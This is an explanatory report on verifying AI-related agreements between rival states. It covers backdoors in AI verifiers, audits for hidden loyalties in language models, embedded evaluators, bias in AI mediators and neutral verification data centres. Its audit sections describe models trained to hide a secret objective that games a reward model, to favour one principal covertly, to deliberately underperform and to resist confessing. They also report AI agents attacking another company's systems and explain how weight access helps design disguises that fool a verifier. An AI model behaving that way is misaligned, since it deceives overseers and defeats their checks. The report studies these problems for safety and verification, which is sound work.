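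They proved that this works for three kinds of task:

- The right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, which is a weighted sum plus a constant.
- The right answer is close to a polynomial, which can also include powers of the inputs and products of them.
- The right answer is close to what mathematicians call a Fourier-heavy function. Examples include yes-or-no decisions that depend on only a few of the inputs.

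The proofs also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a known range. None of the methods requires access to the weights, so a state that can only query the model could use them.

The basic method for linear tasks loses so much precision that, with 1,000 inputs, the model's usual answers must be 20,000 times as precise as the user's final answer. An attacker can still push that final answer up or down within its margin of error. An improved version loses less precision and prevents a consistent push in one direction, as long as the errors in the real data are not malicious.

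Adding up a data centre's computation is a linear task, but two states could do it with a readable program instead of an AI model. They would want a model for harder jobs, such as judging from code and messages what a training run was for. Nobody has shown that such judgements have the mathematical structure these methods need. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can work for every task. If the answers to other questions give no information about the question that matters, the user might as well train a new model.

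### Randomness that neither state controls

In the white-box theorems of 2022 and July 2026, the trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers. If two states generated those numbers together, neither could plant these particular backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest doing this with a coin-flipping protocol, which lets parties who distrust each other produce a random result.

Suppose each state secretly picks a number from 0 to 9. They add the two numbers and keep the last digit, so if State A picks 7 and State B picks 5, the result is 2. As long as one state picks at random and the other does not know its number, the result is random. To stop either state from waiting to hear the other's number before choosing, each first publishes a fingerprint of its number, after adding enough random characters that nobody can work out the number by trial and error. They reveal the numbers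 only after both fingerprints are public. The state that reveals second could still refuse to continue if it disliked the result. The agreement would have to treat that refusal as a breach, since otherwise the state could keep restarting until it got a result it liked.

Both states also need to know that the training used these numbers. They could each repeat the run and compare the weights, or the trainer could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure, an option that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also consider. A joint run verified in either way would block some ways of planting a backdoor but leave others open.

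| Way of planting a backdoor | Would a joint run prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the random numbers | Yes |
| Editing the weights after training | Yes, if both states check the installed copy |
| Putting wrong labels in the training data | No, but both states could examine the data |
| Designing training inputs around a secret key | No |
| Supplying a starting model that already has a backdoor | No |
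| Changing the model in a later update | Only if the states train the update jointly too |

If both states repeat the training run, each has all the examples that could have taught the model a trigger. They are more likely than an ordinary defender to find poisoned labels, because anyone who reads the record of a violation can see that the label "cap kept" is wrong. But with so many records, a random check can miss the wrong labels. If 1,000 out of 10 million were wrong, a random check of 1,000 records would have less than a 10% chance of finding one, and a check of 10,000 would have a 63% chance. Inputs that a rival has designed around a secret key are harder to spot, because their labels may be correct. Drawing the examples at random from records that neither state prepared for the purpose would make this attack more difficult.

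Joint randomness helps most when the trainer supplies only computing power and both sides have agreed on the program and the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a customer who also depends on the trainer's expertise. If State A's engineers design the network, select the data and decide when the model is good enough, State B gains little from choosing half of the random numbers.

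The states would probably also want to start from an existing language model, because training one from scratch is expensive. The joint run would then cover only the final stage of training, and a backdoor already in the starting model might survive it. Unless both states had also witnessed the earlier training, they would still have to inspect the starting model.

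## Audits of language models for hidden loyalties

Two states that start from an existing language model need to know whether anyone has given it a hidden loyalty, a planted tendency to favour one principal while appearing to serve them all. A verifier loyal to State A might read State A's ambiguous logs generously and State B's strictly. Someone plants such a loyalty deliberately, whereas models pick up political bias from ordinary text, and whoever plants it may also train the model to conceal it. Nobody has proved whether inspectors with access to the weights could find a hidden loyalty in an ordinary language model, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers hide something in a model and ask others to find it.

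### An auditing game with four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing contest at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to pursue a secret objective. Four other teams, who knew neither the objective nor the training method, had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

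The language model's secret objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates its answers during training. The trainers gave the language model invented documents saying that reward models give higher scores for odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it began adding chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. It also added features that it had only read about and never practised, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The trainers taught it not to reveal any of this.

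Three teams found the objective within the three days. All three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into patterns, many of which match recognisable concepts. Another technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it was more likely to reveal information.

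The game had only four teams, and the fourth might have failed even with the access the winners had. The winners had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered more.

### A benchmark with 56 altered models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, which can repeat the game as often as researchers like. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model, one at a time, and made four versions of each by varying the training. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor investigated each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

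With ordinary questioning, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for a text, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual conversation format. None of the tools that examined the model's internal activity did as well. They helped a little on some models, but made the auditor slightly less successful on those trained most strongly not to confess.

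The auditor often failed to use helpful evidence it had, which may explain why this result seems to contradict that of the human game. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool picked out internal patterns related to the format of programming problems, yet the auditor kept asking general questions. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they did not have, and the auditor's success rate fell to about 22%. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to make better use of such tools. They did not give the auditor the training data.

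The model that behaved most like a disloyal verifier gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this favouritism, and the internal tools did not help. When a tool made the model invent messages from users, many of the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

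These success rates don't measure how reliable an audit would be. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor always had to name ten suspicions, so it would also have accused a model that hid nothing. Even an auditor that never made false accusations would give limited reassurance. Suppose State B thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival's model has a hidden loyalty. If its auditors find 58% of such loyalties, a clean audit lowers the estimate to about 10%. On the hardest models in the benchmark, the average success rate across all the tools was 22%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the estimate only to about 16%. Repeating the audit would add less reassurance than independent audits would, because an auditor tends to miss the same behaviours each time.

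### Evidence about how a model was made

Auditors seem more likely to find a hidden loyalty when they can check the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely discovered a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data revealed it. Other research suggests that harmful training data can sometimes pass such checks.

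Models that deliberately perform below their ability are also hard to detect by questioning. Such a model would suit a state that wanted its verifier to miss violations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, could not identify these models by questioning alone.

Testing a finished model may come too late. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. As a testing organisation, Apollo stands to gain if companies accept this argument, but the human auditing game also supports it.

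Two states should therefore value evidence about how a model was made more than any amount of questioning. State B would want the training data, the training program, the logs, and copies of the weights saved during training. It would also need proof that these records were complete, since a rival could hand over ten million harmless examples and leave out the thousand that created the hidden loyalty. Huawei's inspectors worked from incomplete code for about six years. Repeating the training and comparing the weights would expose such an omission.

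### What access to the weights costs

A state that has the verifier's weights can run it in secret. If the verifier catches 99% of attempts to disguise a forbidden training run, a state without a copy has a 1% chance of getting its disguise past it. With a copy, the state could test 1,000 disguises, expect about ten to work, and use one of those, while the other state still believed that the verifier was 99% reliable.

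OpenAI warns that it cannot revoke access to a model's weights after releasing them, and that determined attackers could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Retraining a private copy would not change the verifier the two states had installed, but attackers could use the copy to design disguises.

Openness adds little risk when the verifier is a short program that adds up computation, because a state that has read every line still can't lower the total without falsifying the logs. The risk grows with the amount of judgement the verifier exercises, since a state that knows where its judgement fails can exploit the errors. Repeating a training run in both countries gives the best protection against a planted loyalty, but it also gives each state a copy of the verifier to practise deceiving. Even the training data alone might let a state train a similar model and look for mistakes that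 both models make.

The states could instead let inspectors study the weights in a guarded room, without taking a copy, and limit how many records the inspectors could test. The states could also train the model a little more after the inspection, so that disguises developed using the old version would work less reliably. But the inspectors would then have approved a model that was no longer in use.

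### Outside inspectors inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside inspectors see much more than the finished model. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, argued that evaluators should work inside companies, with access like an employee's. This would let evaluators examine internal systems more deeply and let the company keep tighter security than if it sent the material out. The paper recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

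In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

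OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each group has its own terms. Apollo's appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

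| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
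| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether it considers the redactions justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work.

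OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it does not have this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

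The Anthropic arrangement has already produced a dispute about redactions. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the report, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

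A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, because these could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### Why inspection between rival states is harder

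Anthropic refused to share evidence with a committee in a friendly country whose government already works with the company on the security of its models. A rival government would be much less likely to see the same evidence, and its AI developers might be the competitors Anthropic had in mind.

Redaction would not solve the problem, because it controls only what an inspector publishes. METR can know a secret and keep it out of its report, and readers who trust METR can accept its conclusion. But State B's inspector would tell State B everything, as the negotiators of the INF Treaty assumed. State A would therefore have to limit what the inspector saw, and it would probably first withhold the training methods and data, which are also the best evidence of a hidden loyalty. The two states could send a third party instead, but they would have to find one that neither had captured, a problem that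 Crypto AG's customers failed to solve.

The companies also chose their assessors and generally want them to find faults, since an undiscovered flaw could embarrass or harm the company. A state that had planted a loyalty would want inspectors to miss it. It could reject the most skilled inspectors as suspected spies, coach its engineers, and prepare false training records. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the board that controls the company. That committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Two rival governments have no board above them, so they would have to agree in advance on who could settle such a dispute and see the secret evidence.

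Rival states could make inspection easier by training the verifier as a separate project, using older methods that neither side minds revealing. Inspectors from both sides could then see every training record without entering either country's leading laboratories. This verifier would be less capable, though, and might miss disguises that a state had designed with the help of its best models.

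## Impartiality in AI mediators and arbitrators

A model can favour one state even if nobody has deliberately made it loyal to that state. It may have learned from text that takes one country's side, or it may make more mistakes about one country's records. Researchers and arbitration bodies have tried AI mediators and arbitrators, but not in disputes between governments, as far as is publicly known.

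### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the use of the system to help small groups of people in Britain agree on statements about political questions. Each participant first wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statement. The participants then criticised that statement, and the system wrote a new version in response.

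Tessler and colleagues had 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the machine's mediation, but reading one another's opinions alone did not bring people closer.

The participants thought the statements were unbiased, but this is weak evidence that the statements were. The developers trained the machine to maximise approval, and in a group of five a statement can win high approval by pleasing four people, whereas two rival states have no majority to please. The participants also had no secrets to protect and did not have to live with the result. The experiment is good evidence that AI can find wording that people who disagree will accept, which is part of a mediator's job. Evidence about the rest of the job is scarce,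 and a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, still found relatively little research on how well language models perform such tasks.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private arbitration in the United States, introduced an AI arbitrator only for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the system on its own past awards and on examples that experts had labelled. Both parties have to opt in.

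Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties submit their documents and comment on the AI's summaries of their cases. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, signs the final version.

Rival states would probably object to some of these rules. The AI chooses the human who will review its draft, so a captured AI could choose the reviewer least likely to correct it. A party that suspects the human arbitrator of bias can have that person replaced, but the rules contain no similar way to challenge the AI. Once both parties accept the procedure, neither can leave without the other's agreement unless the association decides that the case is unsuitable for it.

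The system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertised time savings of 20–25% and cost savings of 35–45%, which must have been forecasts if no case had finished. It also told reporters that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a time saving of 40–50%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). It does not appear to have published results from decided cases since.

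Courts and legislators have begun to ask who makes the decision when an arbitrator uses AI. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec overturned an award because the human arbitrator had relied on legal sources that an AI system had invented. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court held he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". In September California passed a law that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys arbitrators* (2026) had warned that an early draft would keep the association's AI arbitrator out of California cases. The association's own rules describe the AI's draft as a "preliminary decision", although the association can reply that a human makes the final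 one.

These laws would not bind two governments, but the governments would face the same problem. A human who reviews an AI's draft protects the parties only if they examine the evidence independently. The association's rules normally allow only five working days for this, between the parties' last comments and the award. The more thoroughly the reviewer works, the less time the AI saves and the more the states have to trust the reviewer.

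A sketch that Forethought published in 2026 goes much further. Contracts would automatically send disputes to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator would confirm with the parties beforehand what the contract means, collect documents, interview both sides, and simulate a debate between reasonable points of view before ruling. It might also carry out the ruling by releasing money from a shared account. A party could pay a small fee for a second AI review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and could ultimately go to court.

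Forethought acknowledges that current AI systems may lack the judgement for important cases and have no good way to resolve conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world. It also thinks they cannot yet be verified as neutral to the degree required. Two rival states have no shared court to appeal to, so they would do better to follow one of Forethought's more modest suggestions and run an AI arbitrator alongside human ones without giving its rulings any force. They could compare the two sets of rulings for years before deciding whether to rely on the AI.

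### Four meanings of impartiality

To judge those rulings, the states would first have to agree on what impartiality means. It can mean at least four things:

- Swapping the parties' names swaps the verdict and changes nothing else.
- The system makes mistakes about both parties at the same rates.
- The system protects both parties' secrets equally well.
- The bargain it proposes is fair according to a rule that the parties have accepted.

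One such rule, the Nash solution, selects the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal. In the earlier example of a cap on AI training, State A would accept 60 units or more and State B would accept 80 or less. If each unit matters equally to both, a cap of 70 gives each a gain of 10, for a product of 100. A cap of 78 gives gains of 18 and 2, for a product of only 36, so the rule selects 70.

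A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a verifier makes 50 checks a year in each state, and both states are complying. Its false-alarm rate is 2% for State A and 6% for State B, because State B's data centres use unusual chips and the verifier was trained on few logs from them. On average, it will raise one false alarm a year against State A and three against State B. It still passes the name-swapping test, since it would give the same result for a log whichever state's name was on it.

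The states could equalise the error rates by requiring stronger evidence before the verifier accuses State B. But then the same log could trigger an alarm if it came from State A but not if it came from State B, so the verifier would fail the name-swapping test. They could instead ask State B for more detailed records, though this would expose more of its secrets. Training the verifier on more logs from State B's kind of chip would be better because it would remove the cause of the errors, but State B would have to supply the logs.

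State B could not prove the bias from one year's results. Even if the false-alarm rate were 2% for both states, State B would have about an 8% chance of three or more false accusations in a year. A test on 1,000 records from compliant sites in each state would give much clearer evidence, because rates of 2% and 6% would produce about 20 and 60 false alarms.

Fair bargaining can conflict with secrecy too. If State B's limit is 80 and it knows that the mediator follows the Nash rule, it can infer from a proposal of 70 that State A's limit is 60. State A can work out State B's limit in the same way. If State B's limit was already public, only State A loses a secret.

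### Why equal error rates can mean unequal accusations

Even if a verifier has the same error rates in two states, its accusations against one may be much more reliable than its accusations against the other. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms at 2% of compliant sites in both states. State A breaks the rules at 10% of its sites and State B at 1%. About 83% of the accusations against State A would then be correct, compared with about 31% of those against State B.

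| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sites breaking the rules | 100 | 10 |
| Violations caught | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 18 | About 20 |
| Share of accusations that are true | 83% | 31% |

State B can complain that more than two-thirds of the accusations against it are false. To make accusations against State B as reliable as those against State A, while still catching 90% of violations, the verifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate for State B to about 0.2%. State A could then complain that its compliant sites were about ten times as likely to be accused as State B's.

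If *v* is the share of a state's sites that break the rules, *c* the share of violations the verifier catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are true is *vc* / (*vc* + (1 − *v*)*f*). When *c* and *f* are the same for both states, this share can be equal only if *v* is also the same or the verifier never raises a false alarm. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) makes the same point about scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

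Two rival states would probably do better to require that an AI verifier have the same error rates for both than to require that its accusations be equally reliable against both. They can measure error rates by testing the verifier on records whose correct answers they already know. To measure how reliable its accusations are, they would also need to know how often each state really cheats, which is what they want the verifier to find out. They should agree on the standard before the first accusation, because afterwards each state will prefer whichever standard makes its own treatment look unfair.

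### National bias in language models

Language models treat countries differently, and the language of the question can matter about as much as where the model comes from. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one on seven disputes between the United States and China. It asked, for example, whether a model agreed that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and also whether it agreed with the reverse. A model that agrees with everything will accept both statements, so its answers will cancel out.

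Every model answered each version 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, and the 19,712 answers were scored from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). The five Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all scored below zero. The American models averaged +0.12, with individual models scoring from −0.28 to +0.52, and the European model, from Mistral, scored +0.05.

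All 11 models scored lower in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 on average, which is nearly as large as the gap between the Chinese and American groups. Questions in Portuguese moved the scores by only 0.12, so most of the shift seems specific to Mandarin. Guey and colleagues think the shift probably comes from the models' training text, but they did not alter any of that text to test this. The gap between the two groups also depended on the subject. It was 1.50 for Taiwan and only 0.14 for efforts to replace the dollar.

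A score of zero is the middle of the scale, which may not be the correct position. The American models scored −0.39 on American tariffs, for instance, perhaps because many economists think tariffs do more harm than good. Differences in scores between languages are better evidence of a problem, since the facts are the same in every language.

These results should worry two states whose records are in different languages. A model with political opinions may still read a computer log correctly, however. The states could translate each set of records into the other's language and check that the verdicts stay the same. A panel with one American and one Chinese model would not solve the problem, because using Mandarin shifted both groups of models in the same direction.

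*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) found a different pattern when it tested four older models, one of them Chinese, on five kinds of task based on 722 United Nations Security Council records. Across the tasks, the models tended to make China and Russia look more obstructive than the paper's baselines did, and Britain, France and the United States more supportive. In one task, a model voted on 66 failed resolutions as the representative of each permanent member, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones.

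Choi and colleagues distinguish two definitions of bias. A model can be biased because its picture of a country differs from reality, or because it treats countries unequally even where reality is unequal. They chose the first definition, but one of their tasks fits it poorly. They told the models that a resolution had been vetoed, although it had really passed, and asked which country had most likely cast the veto. The models tended to name Russia, which may be a sensible guess rather than a distorted picture, since Russia has cast many vetoes. Two states would likewise have to decide whether a verifier may be more suspicious of a state with a history of cheating. This could make the verifier more accurate, but it would fail the name-swapping test.

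The foreign-policy advice that AI models give also depends on which country receives it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 scenarios about matters such as military escalation and alliances, then changed the countries' names to produce 66,473 questions. The seven models tested, all from 2024, each showed some bias. They often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to Britain and the United States. It is unclear which side this favours, because a mediator that urged only one state to hold back could keep it out of a war or make it lose a concession. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that such questions often have no correct answer. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

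Telling a model to be neutral may do little to reduce its bias. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked models to judge American, British, Chinese and Soviet accounts of historical events. The models favoured particular national accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect. Swapping the countries' labels sometimes increased the bias, and sometimes the models detected that something was wrong.

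That last result shows a weakness in the name-swapping test. Even when the countries' names are swapped, a model may recognise a country from its chips, place names or style of record-keeping. The states would have to swap those details too, or invent cases that fit either country equally well.

### Good deals that no mediator can guarantee

Even a perfectly impartial mediator cannot secure every agreement that would benefit both sides. Suppose State A could, for a payment, close a laboratory that worries State B. Closing it would cost State A between 0 and 100 units and be worth between 0 and 100 to State B. Every value is equally likely, and each state knows only its own. The mediator asks both states for their figures and, if State B's is higher, proposes a payment halfway between the two.

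If State B's true figure is 80 and State A is honest, State B gains 16 units on average by telling the truth. If State B claims 60 instead, it loses the deal whenever State A's cost is between 60 and 80 but pays less in every other deal, so its average gain rises to 21. State A has a similar reason to exaggerate its cost.

If both states shade their figures as profitably as they can, they will reach a deal only when State B would gain at least 25 units more from the closure than State A would lose. About 44% of the deals that would have benefited both will fail. The failed deals are the least valuable ones, so the states lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

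Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no other procedure could achieve larger total gains in this example. More generally, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal when it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both sides, each side pursues its own interest, both are free to refuse, and no outsider contributes money.

If an outsider charged State B only the cost that State A stated, and paid State A the full value that State B stated, neither state could improve its own price by lying. But if the cost was 30 and the value 80, State B would pay 30, State A would receive 80, and the outsider would have to supply the other 50, equal to the two states' entire joint gain from the deal. Outside money sometimes supports real agreements. For example, the United States gave Egypt and Israel large amounts of aid after their 1979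 peace treaty.

The theorem would still apply to a more intelligent or more honest mediator, because the proof covers every possible procedure. An AI mediator could help if it weakened one of the theorem's assumptions. For example, if both governments let it read their internal papers, it might discover their true limits. But a government that expected this could write misleading papers. The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides already know that a deal is worthwhile. If the closure could not cost State A more than 40 and was certain to be worth at least 60 to State B, both would always gain from a deal at a fixed price of 50.

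### A mediator that withholds what it learns

A mediator can sometimes prevent a war by withholding some of what it knows, as Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani showed in *Mediation and Peace* (2015).

Suppose two states are dividing 100 units. Everyone knows that State A is strong. State B has a one-in-four chance of being strong, and only State B knows whether it is. A war would leave State A with 72 units and State B with 8 if State B is weak, or each with 40 if State B is strong. State B tells the mediator in confidence whether it is strong.

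In the first case, the mediator's proposals always reveal whether State B is strong. It proposes 60 for State A and 40 for State B if State B is strong, and 72 and 28 if State B is weak. Both states would accept, since neither could do better by fighting. But a weak State B would claim to be strong to get 40 instead of 28. The mediator can prevent this by ending the talks, and so allowing a war, in three-eighths of the cases where State B claims to be strong. A weak State B then gets 28 on average by bluffing (5/8 × 40 + 3/8 × 8), the same as by telling the truth.

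Now suppose the mediator also proposes 60 and 40 in two-fifths of the cases where State B admits that it is weak. Admitting weakness is now worth 32.8 on average (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 28). The mediator can therefore deter bluffing by ending the talks only a quarter of the time when State B claims to be strong, which makes a bluff worth 32. State A still accepts 60, because there is a 38% chance that State B is strong, and fighting would bring State A slightly less than 60 on average. If State A knew that State B was weak, it would refuse and fight, which would bring it 72 on average. By keeping State A uncertain, the mediator reduces the risk of war with a strong State B from 37.5% to 25%.

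In Hörner and colleagues' model, a mediator who withholds information in this way can do as well as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement, but only if the parties can speak to the mediator in confidence.

An AI might be better than a person at ending talks as often as it has promised, even when a deal is within reach. The promise deters bluffing only if the mediator keeps it. A human mediator who wants peace will be tempted to try once more, and a weak state that expects this will bluff. The states could fix a program's rules in advance and prevent it from changing them. But a model trained to win the parties' approval, like the Habermas Machine, might prolong the talks just as a human would.

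The states would also have to give up explanations. An AI arbitrator can give reasons for its award, but this mediator would reveal State B's weakness if it explained why it proposed 72 and 28 in one case and 60 and 40 in another. State B could not tell from a single negotiation whether the mediator followed the agreed odds or favoured State A.

For a choice this simple, the states would not need to trust a language model. A short program that both could read would choose the proposal, using random numbers that they had generated together. They would need a language model only if judging State B's strength required assessing complicated evidence. Even then, they could restrict the model's output to one of a few agreed answers, which would go directly to the program. State A's negotiators should not be able to talk to the model, because they would have a strong incentive to extract the secret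 from it.

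## A data centre that both sides can check

A program that both states have read, or a model that they have trained together, still has to run on a machine. Whoever controls that machine might copy the secrets it processes or change the answer it gives. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes building the machine in a neutral country, where both states can watch it, and using it to check what happens in their ordinary data centres.

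The plan is designed for difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, better algorithms get more out of the same chips, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

### Fingerprints at home, tests on neutral ground

Each state would still run its own data centres, but the network cables would have simple verification devices on them. The devices would record what passed between groups of chips and compute a fingerprint of each recording, like those used to check whether two copies of a program match. The host would keep the recordings, and the inspecting state would receive only the fingerprints. These reveal almost nothing about the data, but they prevent the host from later swapping one recording for another.

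For a check, the host would send encrypted recordings to the neutral data centre. Computers there would confirm that the recordings matched the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The inspecting state could test a random sample, chosen after it had received all the fingerprints. If 1% of the host's recordings from March contained forbidden work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those recordings.

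The main attraction of this plan is that each state has to trust only the network devices and one small site, rather than the other's AI chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices within several months, because the devices would not need the most advanced chips. However, the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. If the states could not agree on a design, each could install its own device on the same cable, perhaps with one from a third country, and any mismatch between their fingerprints would raise an alarm. Only the host's device would keep a copy of the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the same goal of monitoring a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust.

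### Checking the hardware and the code

Inspectors from both states would compare the neutral site's walls, cables and computers with the agreed plans. Afterwards, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would show whether anyone had opened a cabinet, without showing what the computers were calculating. The inspectors would return for random checks and for repairs, which would be frequent because AI chips often fail. They would also have to rule out hidden transmitters, which gets harder as transmitters shrink.

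The AI chips are the hardest part to check. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. Cutting up a sample does not prove that the remaining chips are safe, because they may be different, and a single rigged chip inside the site might expose the secrets there. Harack and colleagues suggest surrounding the AI chips with simpler equipment that both states can check. A rigged chip might then read secrets but have no way to send them out.

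The chip could still produce a wrong answer. To guard against this, the two states could run each check once on an American manufacturer's chip and once on a Chinese manufacturer's, then compare the results. They would need software that makes both chips do the arithmetic in the same order, which some researchers have managed for smaller models.

Both states would read the code before it ran, but the inspecting state would want to hide some of its test questions so that the host could not prepare for them. The host might then worry that a secret question would reveal a weakness in its army, such as whether its model recognised a certain camouflage pattern. The host could refuse a test it found suspicious, but refusing a reasonable one would look like an admission of guilt. Harack and colleagues suggest using openly published tests to check the purpose of the secret ones, but do not claim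 to have solved the problem.

### How large the enclosure should be

The devices can enclose a single chip, a whole building or something in between. The size of the enclosure determines how much traffic the devices have to record and how much equipment the inspectors have to check inside it.

| Enclosure | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Control over each chip separately | Large models need many chips, which exchange enormous amounts of data |
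| Pod of dozens to hundreds of chips | Matches the group of chips that trains or runs a model | Repairs may need an inspector present |
| Shipping container | An army can keep its location secret | Sensor readings may reveal the location |
| Whole data centre | Few outside connections to watch | A great deal of equipment inside to check |

Pods look most practical for ordinary data centres. Recording every exchange between the chips inside a pod would be unworkable, but much less data passes between pods.

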